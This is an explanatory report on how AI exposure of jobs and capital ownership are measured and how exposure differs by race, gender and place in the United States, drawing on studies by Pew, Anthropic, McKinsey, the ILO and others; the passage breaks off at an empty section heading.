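# AI Automation, Unequal Job Exposure and Unequal Capital Ownership

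## What are AI exposure and capital ownership, and how are they measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect a household's income by changing the demand for its members' work and the value of what the household owns. Economists gauge the effect on work through AI exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. To gauge the effect on property, they look at capital ownership, meaning who owns the companies, buildings and other assets that pay an income or rise in price. Comparing the two takes some care because exposure data describe occupations, while ownership data describe families.

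Two receptionists, Lee and Morgan, each earn $38,000 a year at the same clinic. Lee owns $40,000 of company shares and Morgan owns none. Suppose the clinic buys software that answers patients' questions, then lays them both off. If similar software raises profits across the economy and share prices rise 10% as a result, Lee gains $4,000. That is small next to a lost salary, but Lee can also sell some shares to pay the rent for a few months while waiting for a decent job. Morgan has no shares to gain from or sell. Lee and Morgan would look the same on a measure of exposure alone, and a measure of wealth alone would not show that AI could do much of their work.

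### Building an exposure score

*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, introduced the method that much of the later research builds on. The method uses O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human raters and an early version of GPT-4 sorted the tasks into three classes. A task is E1 if a chatbot alone could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality, E2 if it needs software built on top of the chatbot to meet that standard, and E0 otherwise. The paper counts quality as unchanged if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped.

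They counted an E1 task as 1, an E2 task as one half and an E0 task as 0, because somebody still has to pay for the extra software that E2 tasks need. Then they averaged over the occupation, giving the tasks that O\*NET labels "core" twice the weight of those it labels "supplemental". They call the result β (beta). Here is the sum for a receptionist, with five invented tasks and invented ratings:

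| Task | Class | Value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer patients' written questions | E1 | 1 | 2 (core) | 2 |
| Book and change appointments | E2 | 0.5 | 2 (core) | 1 |
| Greet patients at the desk | E0 | 0 | 2 (core) | 0 |
| Draft reminder letters | E1 | 1 | 1 (supplemental) | 1 |
| Reorder office supplies | E2 | 0.5 | 1 (supplemental) | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 8 | 4.5 |

Dividing 4.5 by 8 gives a β of 0.56, close to the 58% that *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) lists for real receptionists and information clerks.

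Exposure scores depend considerably on the assumptions behind them. The receptionist scores 0.38 if only E1 tasks count and 0.75 if E2 tasks also count in full. The same choice changes the national totals. On the human ratings, 3% of US workers have more than half their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone, and 49% do once every plausible add-on exists. The usually quoted figure, 19%, uses β. The rating of a single task can also change the result. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating tasks that older software can already handle, such as making reservations. If the booking task is re-rated as E0, the receptionist's β drops to 0.44, which takes the occupation out of the "more than half" class.

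The choice of rater is the largest source of instability found so far. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models from three vendors the same tasks and instructions. Depending on the model, the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%. The ranking of jobs varied much less, with rank correlations between pairs of models from 0.74 to 0.92 (1 would be perfect agreement). American data have the same problem. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from Cohere Labs, describes a test in which Yin and colleagues had three newer models apply the 2023 rubric and got average exposure levels that differed 3.6-fold. A finding that one group's jobs are more exposed than another's can therefore hold when the rater changes, but a count of "highly exposed" workers is much less reliable and means little without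 the rater and cut-off used.

### From occupations to groups of people

A group of people has no exposure score of its own. Researchers multiply each occupation's score by the share of the group who work in it, and add up the results:

group exposure = sum over occupations of (share of the group in the occupation × β of the occupation)

In a town where everyone is either a receptionist, with an exposure score of 0.56, or a roofer, with a score of 0.06, a group that is 60% receptionists and 40% roofers scores 0.36. A group that is 20% receptionists and 80% roofers scores 0.16. The whole gap comes from the mix of jobs, because the calculation doesn't account for how individuals do their jobs. If receptionists in one group mostly write letters and those in the other mostly greet visitors, the formula still gives both sets of receptionists 0.56.

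Henseke and colleagues partly avoid this problem with a British survey in which workers rate how important each of up to 44 activities is in their own job, so two people with the same job title can have different scores. Even so, when average exposure in Britain rose by 4.5 percentile points between 2017 and 2023–24, almost all of the rise came from changes in which occupations people held rather than changes within those occupations. This is somewhat reassuring for studies that have only job titles to work with. Another gap is harder to fill. The US employment data that Eloundou and colleagues used mostly leave out self-employed and undocumented workers, whose share varies between groups.

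### Four kinds of measure

β is a measure of *potential exposure*, what AI could do whether or not anyone uses it that way. An older index by the economists Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans belongs to the same family but skips the rating of tasks. They connect progress in particular AI applications to the human abilities that O\*NET lists for each occupation, so a job scores high if it draws heavily on abilities in which AI has advanced. Measures like these are good for locating the work that AI could change. They do not separate augmentation, where AI helps a person do a task that the person still performs, from displacement, where employers need fewer people; Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure so as to leave that question open. Nor do they bear on timing. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, reviewed the main measures and found that they rate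 technical feasibility while ignoring the economic, legal and social factors that decide how likely and how fast adoption is.

The 2023 scores are also dated. The raters had that year's models in mind, and AI has improved greatly since, so some tasks they marked E0 would probably be rated differently now. Lund and colleagues point out that O\*NET describes American jobs, which limits its use in other countries. Humlum and Vestergaard, studying chatbots in Denmark, could cover only the occupations with a clean match between the American and international classifications. Even in the United States, a single score may be unreliable. Lund and colleagues cite work by Frank and colleagues, who compared a decade of exposure measures and found them weakly and sometimes negatively correlated with each other.

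*Observed use* measures exposure from records of what people do with AI instead of raters' opinions. In March 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, combined the 2023 ratings with its own usage data. It counted a task as covered if the raters had judged it feasible and Claude's work-related traffic contained enough of it. It gave full weight to use that automated the task and half weight to use that only assisted a person. Anthropic then averaged the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on them. In computing and mathematical occupations, β was 94% and observed coverage was 33%. The 2023 raters also marked authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it.

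This is better evidence than β that AI has reached a job. But it comes from one company's customers, who use the product heavily for coding. The 30% of workers with zero coverage are those whose tasks appeared too rarely in Claude's traffic to meet a minimum count, and some of them may well use another company's product. Surveys avoid that bias by asking workers directly, but they give less detail about which tasks workers use AI for. In figures that Henseke and colleagues cite, 43% of US workers and 36% of UK workers used generative AI at work by early 2026. Neither usage data nor surveys show whether employers will need fewer people.

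*Projected displacement* is an estimate of how many jobs AI will eliminate. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) forecasts employment for every occupation, most recently from 2024 to 2034. Anthropic compared these forecasts with its own measure and found that for every 10 percentage points of extra coverage, forecast growth was 0.6 points lower. It found no such relation with β alone. The link is slight, and two estimates that agree may both be wrong. The BLS also forecasts total employment, so an occupation may be expected to shrink for reasons unrelated to AI, such as ageing customers or cheap imports. Such forecasts have a poor record. Anthropic cites a prominent estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring, but a decade later most of those jobs had kept growing at a healthy rate. The BLS has generally predicted the direction of change correctly, but its forecasts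 have been little better than extending past trends in a straight line.

The remaining approach sets aside the question of who will lose a job and asks who could cope if it happened. Manning and Aguirre pair β with an index of *adaptive capacity* for 356 occupations, covering 95.9% of the US workforce. The index has four parts:

- the median net liquid wealth of the people in the occupation, which is total wealth without the value tied up in homes, businesses and vehicles, less unsecured debt;
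- how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, with more credit for matches to large and growing ones;
- how dense employment is in the places where the workers live;
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score, because older workers usually have more trouble finding comparable work.

Manning and Aguirre express each part in standard deviations from the mean, average the four, and rank the occupations from 0 to 1. They say they chose equal weights for simplicity. Jobs with similar exposure can differ widely in adaptive capacity. General secretaries and administrative assistants have a β of 59% and computer network architects 56%, but the secretaries rank at 0.14 on adaptive capacity and the network architects at 0.99.

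This index comes closest to combining work and wealth in one number, but it gives Lee and Morgan, both receptionists, the same adaptive capacity because it uses the median wealth for their occupation. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that occupation averages hide such differences. The index also treats wealth only as a buffer. An occupation whose members keep their savings in bank deposits scores the same as one whose members hold the same amount in shares, although only the shareholders stand to gain if AI makes companies more profitable.

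### Capital income, net worth and equity

Capital income is income from owning assets: dividends, interest, rent, business profit and gains in asset prices. If Lee's shares rise by $4,000 and Lee keeps them, Lee is richer but has received no cash, and income surveys generally won't count the gain until Lee sells. Much of what shareholders gain in a boom therefore appears first in wealth data.

The usual measure of wealth is net worth. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Family Wealth from 1989 to 2013* (2014) defines it as a family's total assets, both financial (such as bank accounts and shares) and real (such as houses), minus its liabilities. Net worth is a poor measure of a person's stake in AI. If Morgan owns a flat worth $200,000 with a $160,000 mortgage, Morgan's net worth is $40,000, the same as Lee's. But higher company profits would raise the flat's value only indirectly,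 if at all, through local house prices. Morgan also couldn't spend that $40,000 quickly after losing a job.

Equity, meaning ownership shares in companies, therefore needs to be measured separately. (Home equity, the value of a house less its mortgage, is something else.) People hold equity directly, in their own name, or indirectly, through mutual funds and retirement accounts. Suppose Lee has $10,000 in directly held shares and $30,000 in a stock fund inside a workplace retirement plan. Both rise with the market, but in the United States taking money out of a retirement plan early usually means paying income tax and a penalty, so Lee could readily use only the $10,000 in the month after a layoff. Indirect holdings also make ownership look more evenly spread than it is, because a worker with $500 in a retirement fund that buys shares counts as an equity owner, just as the founder of a software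 company does.

Averages need the same caution, because the median and the mean can differ widely. If five families have net worths of $5,000, $50,000, $200,000, $600,000 and $9,145,000, the median, or middle value, is $200,000, while the mean, the total divided by the number of families, is $2 million. If the richest family's shares then gain $1 million, the mean rises by $200,000 and the median does not change. The median better shows how a typical family would get through a layoff, but the mean is more useful for working out who will collect the gains from capital, because a group's mean multiplied by its number of families gives its total holdings.

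The median and the mean can even move in opposite directions. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that median family income rose 7% after inflation while mean income fell 6%, because incomes slipped at the top and grew modestly lower down. Figures for single assets can also mislead, because the Federal Reserve's survey charts give the percentage of families who hold an asset, but the median and mean among those holders only. If many families open small share accounts, the median holding among owners can fall although nobody has become poorer.

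### The two ownership datasets

Most of what economists know about who owns American capital comes from the Survey of Consumer Finances, which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has run in its present form every three years since 1989. Interviewers from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ask families about each of their assets, debts and sources of income. The sample includes very wealthy families, whom ordinary surveys tend to miss. According to the Congressional Research Service, Census Bureau data understate both mean and total family wealth. Manning and Aguirre take their liquid wealth figures from a Census Bureau survey, but they use medians, so missing wealth at the top should have little effect on their results.

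The survey's unit is the family, so a married couple has one balance sheet, whoever's name is on the accounts. This makes it hard to compare women and men. Bricker, Goodman and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2021) found in *A Wealth of Information* that estimates considerably understate inequality among individuals when they ignore unequal holdings within families. The survey also lags behind current conditions. The Federal Reserve's *2025 Survey of Consumer Finances* page scheduled the latest interviews for March to December 2025, and the income questions cover the previous year, so even the newest survey has no data on 2026.

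The Distributional Financial Accounts, also from the Federal Reserve, fill the gaps between surveys with quarterly estimates that go back to 1989. Federal Reserve economists take the quarterly national totals for each kind of asset and debt and divide them among groups of households in the proportions the survey found. They interpolate those proportions between surveys and project them forward after the latest one. A rise in share prices therefore appears in the accounts within months, while a change in who holds the shares may not appear until the next survey. The accounts also include the value of traditional company and government pensions, which the survey's measure of net worth leaves out, so the two sources can give different wealth gaps for the same groups in the same year. Because the accounts divide up totals, they give a group's share and mean but not its median, so figures for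 the typical family have to come from the survey.

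## Which racial groups, and which women and men, hold the jobs most exposed to AI?

Two rankings of American workers by race are in opposite order. In Pew Research Center's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* (2023), Asian workers were the most likely to hold a highly exposed job, followed by White, Black and Hispanic workers. In November 2026, the consultancy McKinsey projected how much of the work taken over by automation would reduce the number of people employers need. Latino workers rank highest on that measure, followed by Black, White and Asian workers, according to Gioino's *As AI reshapes work, Black and Latino workers are 20% likelier* (2026).

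The two rankings are compatible. The 2023 study counts people whose jobs AI could change, for better or worse, and excludes robots, while McKinsey counts hours of work that employers would no longer need and includes both robots and software.

### Where Asian and White workers come first

The 2023 method relied on judgement. The O\*NET database rates the importance of 41 general activities, such as "getting information" or "performing general physical activities", in each occupation. The Pew Research Center team discussed these activities until they agreed how exposed each one was to AI, rating 16 as high, 16 as medium and nine as low. For each of 873 occupations, they then calculated how important the high-exposure activities were relative to the rest. For mechanical drafters, who prepare detailed drawings of machines, the high-exposure activities averaged 3.28 on a five-point importance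 scale and the low-exposure ones 2.36. For nannies, the averages were 2.36 and 3.03. The team classed the quarter of occupations where high-exposure activities had the greatest relative importance as "most exposed", and used a second ranking to identify the "least exposed" quarter.

Pew Research Center found that 19% of all workers in 2022 held jobs in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. The share was 24% for Asian workers, 20% for White workers, 15% for Black workers and 13% for Hispanic workers. These figures show whose work is closest to what AI does, but not how much work AI could do, because the method always puts a quarter of occupations in the top group.

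The groups differ even more in how likely they are to hold the least exposed jobs. Among Hispanic workers, 34% held one of these jobs. Black workers were also more likely to hold one of the least exposed jobs than one of the most exposed, by about 10 percentage points, while Asian workers were more likely to hold one of the most exposed, by 6 points. Pew Research Center attributed these differences to the kind of work people do. Asian workers are more likely than average to have professional or technical jobs, and foreign-born workers, about half of whom are Hispanic, are more likely to work in construction, maintenance and production. The most exposed jobs paid $33 an hour on average and the least exposed $20, so for now high exposure goes with a fairly good job.

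Later studies of actual AI use point the same way as these ratings, which date from a time when chatbots were new. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025), a working paper from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, uses records of what people ask Claude to do instead of the 2023 panel's judgement. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns took the share of Claude conversations that matched each of 19,530 O\*NET tasks, gave more weight to tasks workers perform often, added up the tasks in each occupation, and matched the occupations to the government's 2024 household survey of employment.

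The exposure score measures observed use. An occupation's score is its share of all Claude conversations, rather than the share of its own tasks that AI handles. College and university teachers score 20%, mostly because the employment survey merges 37 kinds of teacher (of business, engineering, geography and so on) into one occupation. None of the 37 accounts for more than 1.2% of conversations.

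The two studies differ on some activities. For example, the 2023 panel expected AI to have a large effect on operating vehicles and equipment, but no Claude conversation matched that activity. Yet the order of exposure was much the same in both, with Asian workers well ahead, followed by White workers, then Black and Hispanic workers. Because the methods are so different, this agreement is decent evidence that the order is real for AI software.

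Asian workers' lead was considerably wider in the 2025 study. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns point out that they used a different race variable, which may explain part of the difference. The data probably explain some of the rest, because software developers and computer programmers together accounted for about 14% of the conversations, and a group with many programmers will score high on any measure based on Claude's traffic.

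Anthropic's March 2026 measure of coverage, which also draws on Claude's traffic, shows a similar pattern. According to Outlook Business' *What Jobs Will AI Replace?*, White workers were 65.1% of the quarter of workers with the highest coverage and 54.5% of workers with none. TechInformed reports that workers in the high-coverage group were almost twice as likely to be Asian. All other workers combined must therefore be a smaller share of the high-coverage group than of the group with none. The employment data come from August to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, so AI had not yet had time to change who held these jobs.

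Schooling probably explains much of the order. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns found large differences in exposure between levels of schooling, and exposure rises with education within each large racial group. In their data, 30% of workers with at least a bachelor's degree hold high-exposure jobs. Chatbots are good at writing, analysis and programming, and degrees lead to jobs made up of such work, so a group with many graduates will have high exposure whatever its race. The paper suggests that education is the more direct cause of the gaps between groups, though it does not calculate how much of the racial gap would remain if every group had the same schooling.

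Another of its results helps explain how the ranking can flip. Anthropic labels a conversation as automation if the person hands the task over, and otherwise as augmentation. The ten occupations that leaned most towards augmentation paid an average of $55 an hour, compared with $33 for the ten that leaned most towards automation and about $38 for all workers. If that pattern carries over from chatbot conversations to employers' decisions, the best-paid exposed workers would mostly get help from AI, and lower-paid ones would be more likely to lose work.

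### Why McKinsey's order is the reverse

McKinsey's projections try to separate displacement from augmentation. EconoTimes' *McKinsey says AI may widen US mobility gaps by race* reports that the McKinsey Institute for Economic Mobility mapped the activities in about 900 occupations and compared the demand for labour in 2025 with projected demand in 2035. Automation would take over a similar share of hours in every racial group, but displacement would account for 40% of those hours for Black workers and 41% for Latino workers, compared with 37% for White workers and 36% for Asian workers. Augmentation would account for the rest.

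Which of these happens depends on the kind of task. McKinsey assumes that employers are most likely to hand over work that is standardised, easy to check and unlikely to do much harm if done wrong, such as answering a routine billing question rather than adjusting a patient's dose of medicine. Suppose a billing clerk and a nurse each spend ten hours a week on tasks that AI could take on. The clerk spends seven of those hours on routine questions and three on disputed bills. The nurse spends two on routine forms and eight on treatment decisions, for which AI can gather the records but a person has to answer for the result. The employer then needs seven fewer hours from the clerk but only two fewer from the nurse. Gioino reports that tasks like the billing question make up a larger share of Black and Latino workers' hours.

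Physical activities take up 35% of Black workers' hours and 39% of Latino workers' hours, against 26% for White workers. A study that ignores robots counts most of that time as not automatable, which is a large part of why Hispanic workers appeared to have such low exposure in 2023. When robots are included, hours spent packing, lifting and driving also count as automatable, which is presumably why McKinsey finds similar automatable shares for groups with very different scores for AI software.

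The evidence is less clear on whether physical work also raises the displaced share. EconoTimes explains the racial gap partly by saying that generative AI, to which the other groups are more exposed, more often augments work than replaces it. But Duwain Pinder, a McKinsey partner, told Gioino that displacement "doesn't vary significantly between cognitive and physical work". If Pinder is right, the gap comes mostly from how routine the tasks are, and relatively little from whether they are physical or cognitive. The ranking would then depend less on progress in robotics than it first seems to.

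The gap in displaced hours between racial groups is modest, at most 2.5 percentage points. If, for simplicity, automation takes over 50% of each group's hours, displacement would remove 20.5% of Latino workers' current hours, 20% of Black workers', 18.5% of White workers' and 18% of Asian workers'.

McKinsey also estimates that Black and Latino workers would be about 20% more likely than White workers to need a new occupation by 2035. Nationally, roughly 11 million people, or about 7% of employees, would need one, so a 20% difference means roughly one more person in every hundred. If every occupation keeps its present mix of workers, total hours would grow for every group between 2025 and 2035, by 1.4% for Latino workers, 2.1% for Black workers, 3.4% for White workers and 5.8% for Asian workers.

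The losses would be concentrated, though, and severe in some occupations. Black workers are overrepresented in each of the six occupations with the steepest projected declines. They hold 37% of the jobs sorting and processing mail, about three times their share of the workforce, and EconoTimes reports that demand for that work would fall by more than half. AI may not be the only cause, since people also send fewer letters than they used to. Latino workers hold 43% of the jobs packing goods by hand, 2.3 times their share of the workforce. A chart caption in Gioino's article calls the declining jobs "most exposed to AI", which muddles the disagreement because hand packing is one of the less exposed jobs by the 2023 study's definition.

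McKinsey also reports that White workers are 30% to 50% more likely than Black and Latino workers to be employed in the areas where it expects AI-related capital to concentrate over the next two decades, such as AI software, semiconductors, robotics and biotechnology. This difference concerns the gains from AI, so it would matter even if the displacement estimates proved wrong.

These projections may well be wrong in places, because they come from a consultancy's own model and depend on its assumptions about which tasks employers will automate. The parent study, *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), describes its estimates as "model outputs under a base set of assumptions". It estimates that 6 million to 16 million people may need a new occupation, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how far that reduces the demand for labour. An error that affects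 every occupation alike, such as a wrong guess about the pace of adoption, would raise or lower the figures for all the groups and probably not change their order. An error about particular occupations could change the order. If robots remain bad at packing boxes, for instance, the Latino figure would drop more than the others, and the whole gap is only five points. McKinsey expects the cost of equipment to slow the automation of physical work.

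McKinsey reached a similar conclusion in 2023, when it expected Black and Hispanic workers to suffer as demand for food and production workers shrank, according to The Star's *Women workers to be hurt more than men by AI wave* (2023). The result is therefore stable across two rounds of McKinsey's modelling, but this is otherwise weak support because the rounds presumably share many assumptions. An independent study that separated displacement from augmentation by race would be much stronger evidence.

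### Women, men and office work

Women are more exposed than men to AI software on nearly every measure, but the size of the gap varies widely. In the 2023 study, 21% of women and 17% of men held jobs in the most exposed quarter. Men were more likely to be in the least exposed jobs, at 24%, because they do more of the construction, production and repair work. Women were about as likely to be in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. This fits the split in women's employment between offices and care, since childcare workers and nannies are among the least exposed.

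In 2022, 14.6 million women and nearly 13 million men held the most exposed jobs, so women made up about 53% of the group. Pew Research Center found that the women were more concentrated in a few occupations. Five occupations, largely administrative, accounted for 40% of the highly exposed women, while the top five for men accounted for 28% of the highly exposed men. Sales representatives were the largest group among the men, at about 825,000.

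The later studies also found women more exposed than men. In Anthropic's data, women were 54.4% of the workers with the highest coverage and 38.8% of those with none, Outlook Business reports. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns found that women were more exposed in every racial group except Asian workers, though the difference was too small to rule out chance for Black, Native American and multiracial workers. They suggest that the Asian exception has to do with schooling, since Asian men are more likely than Asian women to have advanced education, while the reverse is true in the workforce as a whole. Among highly educated workers of all groups, the gap nearly disappears.

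Women and men with postgraduate degrees have similar exposure. The difference appears at lower levels of education, where women without a degree often work at desks and men without one often work with tools or machinery.

Goldman, Coan and Gallagher Robbins (2026) considered vulnerability as well as exposure in *AI and Emerging Risks for Women Workers*, published by the National Partnership for Women & Families, an advocacy group. Women are 47% of all workers but 83% of workers in the 15 "AI-vulnerable" occupations they examined, so a working woman is about five and a half times as likely as a working man to be in one of those occupations.

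The 83% is so much higher than 53% because of how they chose the 15 occupations. They took those that Manning and Aguirre's index identifies as combining the highest exposure with the lowest adaptive capacity. This rule excludes exposed workers with savings and easily transferable skills, such as the computer network architects described earlier, and keeps secretaries and clerks. The 83% therefore describes the exposed workers least able to adapt, not the exposed workforce in general.

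The result does not seem to depend on stopping at 15 occupations. Manning and Aguirre's own count of exposed workers with low adaptive capacity, about 6 million people, is also more than 80% women. But any weakness in their index, including its equal weights, also affects the result.

Goldman and colleagues then broke the 15 occupations down by race, using a large Census Bureau survey from 2019 to 2023. To include people who had recently left a job, they counted everyone aged 16 or over who had worked in the previous twelve months, which gives a larger total than counting only current employees. White women, Latinas, and American Indian and Alaska Native women each hold nearly twice as large a share of these jobs as of all jobs. For Black women and multiracial women, the share is more than one and a half times as large.

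Women of colour hold 31% of the jobs in the 15 occupations, compared with less than a fifth of all jobs. White women hold about 52%, which makes them the largest group. Women of colour have a larger share in some of the occupations, including 46% of the interviewers who decide whether people qualify for government programmes and 45% of interpreters and translators. Men are the majority in only one of the 15, property appraisers and assessors.

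Both racial rankings hide differences between women and men. White women are heavily over-represented in the vulnerable jobs, although White workers as a whole do fairly well in McKinsey's projections. Latinas are over-represented to a similar degree, although Hispanic workers as a whole ranked last in the 2023 exposure study. A single figure for Hispanic workers averages women who process insurance claims with men who lay roofs, and these jobs differ greatly in their exposure to AI.

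Occupation scores also miss any difference in how much women and men use AI. Goldman and colleagues cite an analysis of 18 studies that found a 25% gap between women's and men's use of generative AI tools. The gap has been closing. By July 2025, people with typically female names were a slight majority of ChatGPT users, but more than 70% of ChatGPT messages are unrelated to work, so this is weak evidence about use at work. If women in exposed jobs do use AI less at work, they would benefit less from augmentation and be no safer from an employer who buys software to do their tasks.

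Women are also more exposed than men almost everywhere outside the United States. *Generative AI and jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), published by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, presents an index based on surveys of workers, expert reviews, AI models and nearly 30,000 descriptions of real work. According to UN News (2025), jobs at the highest risk of automation make up 4.7% of women's employment worldwide and 2.4% of men's. In high-income countries, the figures are 9.6% for women and 3.5% for men, according to a summary from Aix-Marseille University. The gap is probably wider there because richer countries have more office jobs.

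The same summary reports that in Europe and Central Asia, 39% of women's jobs and 26% of men's have some exposure to AI, including jobs it would only partly change. In the highest exposure category, the shares are 8.6% and 3.3%. Women's share is 1.5 times men's on the looser definition and 2.6 times on the stricter one. The relative gap in the American result also widens as the definition moves from "AI could change this job" towards "AI could take most of this job away".

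A newer ILO brief, from March 2026, looked at how women and men are divided among occupations. The Manila Bulletin (2026) reports that women were more exposed than men in 88% of the countries the ILO analysed, and that in several, including the Philippines, more than 40% of women's employment was exposed. About 29% of occupations held mostly by women have some exposure to generative AI, compared with 16% of those held mostly by men. These last two figures are shares of occupations, not of workers, so a small occupation counts as much as a large one. The gap depends on which jobs a country's women hold, and in 12% of countries women were not more exposed.

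### If machines learn manual work

All the findings so far, except McKinsey's projection, concern software. Men and Hispanic workers have low exposure scores because many of them do physical work that a chatbot can't, such as unloading lorries. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson examined what would happen to the rankings if robots became capable and adaptable enough to do such work, in their October 2026 working paper *How exposed is work to robotics?*

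They built the measure much as Felten, Raj and Seamans built their earlier index for AI. They used 78 academic, industry and standards documents to list 16 things robots may be able to do, such as grasping objects, moving over rough ground or helping a person lift something. An AI model then scored how closely each capability relates to each of the 52 abilities that O\*NET lists, such as manual dexterity or oral expression. It did this from the viewpoints of a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a safety inspector in turn. An occupation scores high if the abilities it depends on most are closely related to what robots may do. Scores are in standard deviations, and 0 is the average occupation.

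The order of jobs came out almost exactly opposite to the order for AI software. Across 22 broad job families the rank correlation between the two was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect reversal. These are the mean scores for some of the families:

| Job family | Robotics score | AI software score |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transport and moving goods | 1.01 | −0.73 |
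| Production | 0.98 | −0.80 |
| Cleaning and grounds maintenance | 0.69 | −1.12 |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| Healthcare support | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Business and financial | −1.03 | 1.19 |

The gender gap also reverses for robotics. Sartor and colleagues sorted occupations into 20 equal groups by the share of women in them. The average robotics score was 1.11 in the group with the lowest share of women and −0.48 in the group with the highest. Jobs near the top of the robotics ranking include pile-driver operators, logging equipment operators and lorry drivers. Some jobs held mostly by women also rank near the top, such as sewing machine operators.

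The racial pattern is much weaker. Robotics exposure declines modestly as an occupation's share of Asian workers rises, and the paper finds no clear trend with the share of White or Black workers. It does not describe a trend for Hispanic workers, who would be the most interesting case because McKinsey finds that they spend a larger share of their hours on physical tasks than any other group does.

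The lack of a trend for Black workers seems at odds with McKinsey's finding that they spend 35% of their hours on physical tasks. The mismatch may arise partly because the paper plots each occupation once, regardless of size, so a concentration of Black workers in a few large occupations would barely show. The kind of physical work may also matter. Kitchen and hospital jobs involve a lot of standing, lifting and carrying, but their robotics scores are near the average. Settling this would require multiplying the scores by each group's employment, using the formula from the previous section.

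The reversal calls for caution because the scores rank how closely work is related to what robots may one day do, without regard to whether the robots work yet, what they cost or whether anyone would be allowed to use them. Airline pilots, for example, rank 14th out of 774 occupations. The paper describes the index as an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work and warns that, as with AI exposure scores, the ranking is more reliable than the levels. Robots would also affect fewer people: 18% of workers are in industries with high exposure to robots, compared with 43% in industries with high exposure to AI software.

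Office workers already use software that could replace some of their tasks, while general-purpose robots that could do a roofer's or a cleaner's job are still mostly an ambition. So for the next few years, the software rankings are probably the better guide to who will be affected first. But robotics exposure is concentrated in lower-paid work, which AI software has tended to affect less. Over a longer period, the groups that look sheltered today, particularly men without degrees and Latino workers, have the most to lose from assuming they will stay that way.

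### Which rankings survive a change of measure

| What the study measures | Racial groups, highest first | Women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs AI could change (Pew Research Center) | Asian, White, Black, Hispanic | Women higher |
| Share of Claude conversations (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns) | Asian, White, then Black and Hispanic | Women higher, except among Asian workers |
| Tasks covered by Claude (Anthropic) | Asian and White workers over-represented | Women higher |
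| Exposure with low adaptive capacity (Goldman and colleagues) | White women, Latinas and Native women most over-represented | Women far higher |
| Displaced share of automated hours (McKinsey) | Latino, Black, White, Asian | Women more likely to need a new occupation, in the 2023 projection |
| Closeness to what robots may do (Sartor and colleagues) | Little pattern; slightly lower where more workers are Asian | Men higher |

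The ranking of racial groups depends on the measure. Asian and White workers are the most exposed when researchers measure how much of a job AI software could do or already does, whether they rely on judgement or on records of use. That order depends on counting work that AI helps with together with work it replaces. It reverses when McKinsey counts only replaced hours and includes those that robots might take. The evidence for the first ranking is stronger, because separate teams found it with different methods. McKinsey's ranking is closer to what a worker would worry about, but it rests on one firm's model and on gaps of a few percentage points.

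The gender ranking is more consistent. Women are more exposed than men to AI software in every study here of the whole workforce and in 88% of the countries in the ILO's latest brief. McKinsey also projected in 2023 that women would be 1.5 times as likely as men to need a new occupation. The ranking reverses only for robots, to which men are more exposed. The gap between women and men is four percentage points when measured by who holds the most exposed jobs, and more than fivefold when measured by who holds exposed jobs and would struggle to replace them.

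The evidence of AI exposure is most reliable for clerical work. The 2023 panel rated data entry keyers among the most exposed workers, and by 2026 Claude's observed coverage of their tasks had reached 67%, according to TechInformed. Much office work is standardised and easy to check, features McKinsey associates with displacement, and Ramírez and colleagues identify office and administrative support as one of the main sources of declining employment. Women hold most of these jobs. White women hold the majority of the most vulnerable ones, while Latinas, Black women and Native women are all overrepresented in them.

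## How do exposure and ownership vary from place to place?

Almost every town has clerical jobs, but work in finance, law and software clusters in a few large cities, so those cities have the highest exposure to AI software. Sartor and colleagues, who extended their robotics scores from occupations to places, found that 58% of New York City's workers are in industries with high exposure to AI software, compared with 43% nationally. But 62% of the city's workers are in industries with low exposure to robots, compared with 46% nationally. Washington, Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area have similar patterns. States that rely more on manufacturing, mining and transport tend to have the opposite pattern. The share of workers in industries highly exposed to robots is 12% in New York State, 23% in Indiana and 24% in Kentucky.

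To produce these figures, Sartor and colleagues averaged twice, scoring each industry by its national mix of occupations and then each county by its 2019 mix of industries. An industry counts as highly exposed if its score is more than half a standard deviation above the average. A cleaner at a Manhattan bank therefore counts as working in a high-AI industry. The bank's headquarters also gets the same score as its small-town branch, though the headquarters has more analysts and the branch has more tellers. The method is good for showing whether a region's exposure is relatively high or low, but less good for counting the people whose own jobs are exposed.

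*On-the-Job Exposure to AI Among Lower-Income Workers* (Kneebone and Holmes, 2025), a brief for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, counts people by occupation instead. It applies Pew Research Center's ratings of work activities to a large 2023 Census Bureau survey and finds that about 30.6 million people, or 17% of workers, held a job in the most exposed quarter of occupations. Dividing its count for each state by the state's number of workers gives shares from 14% in Mississippi to 21% in Maryland. The share is 32% in the District of Columbia, which is a city. Most states contain both office districts and farm or factory towns, so state averages hide much of the difference between places.

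### The same exposure from different jobs

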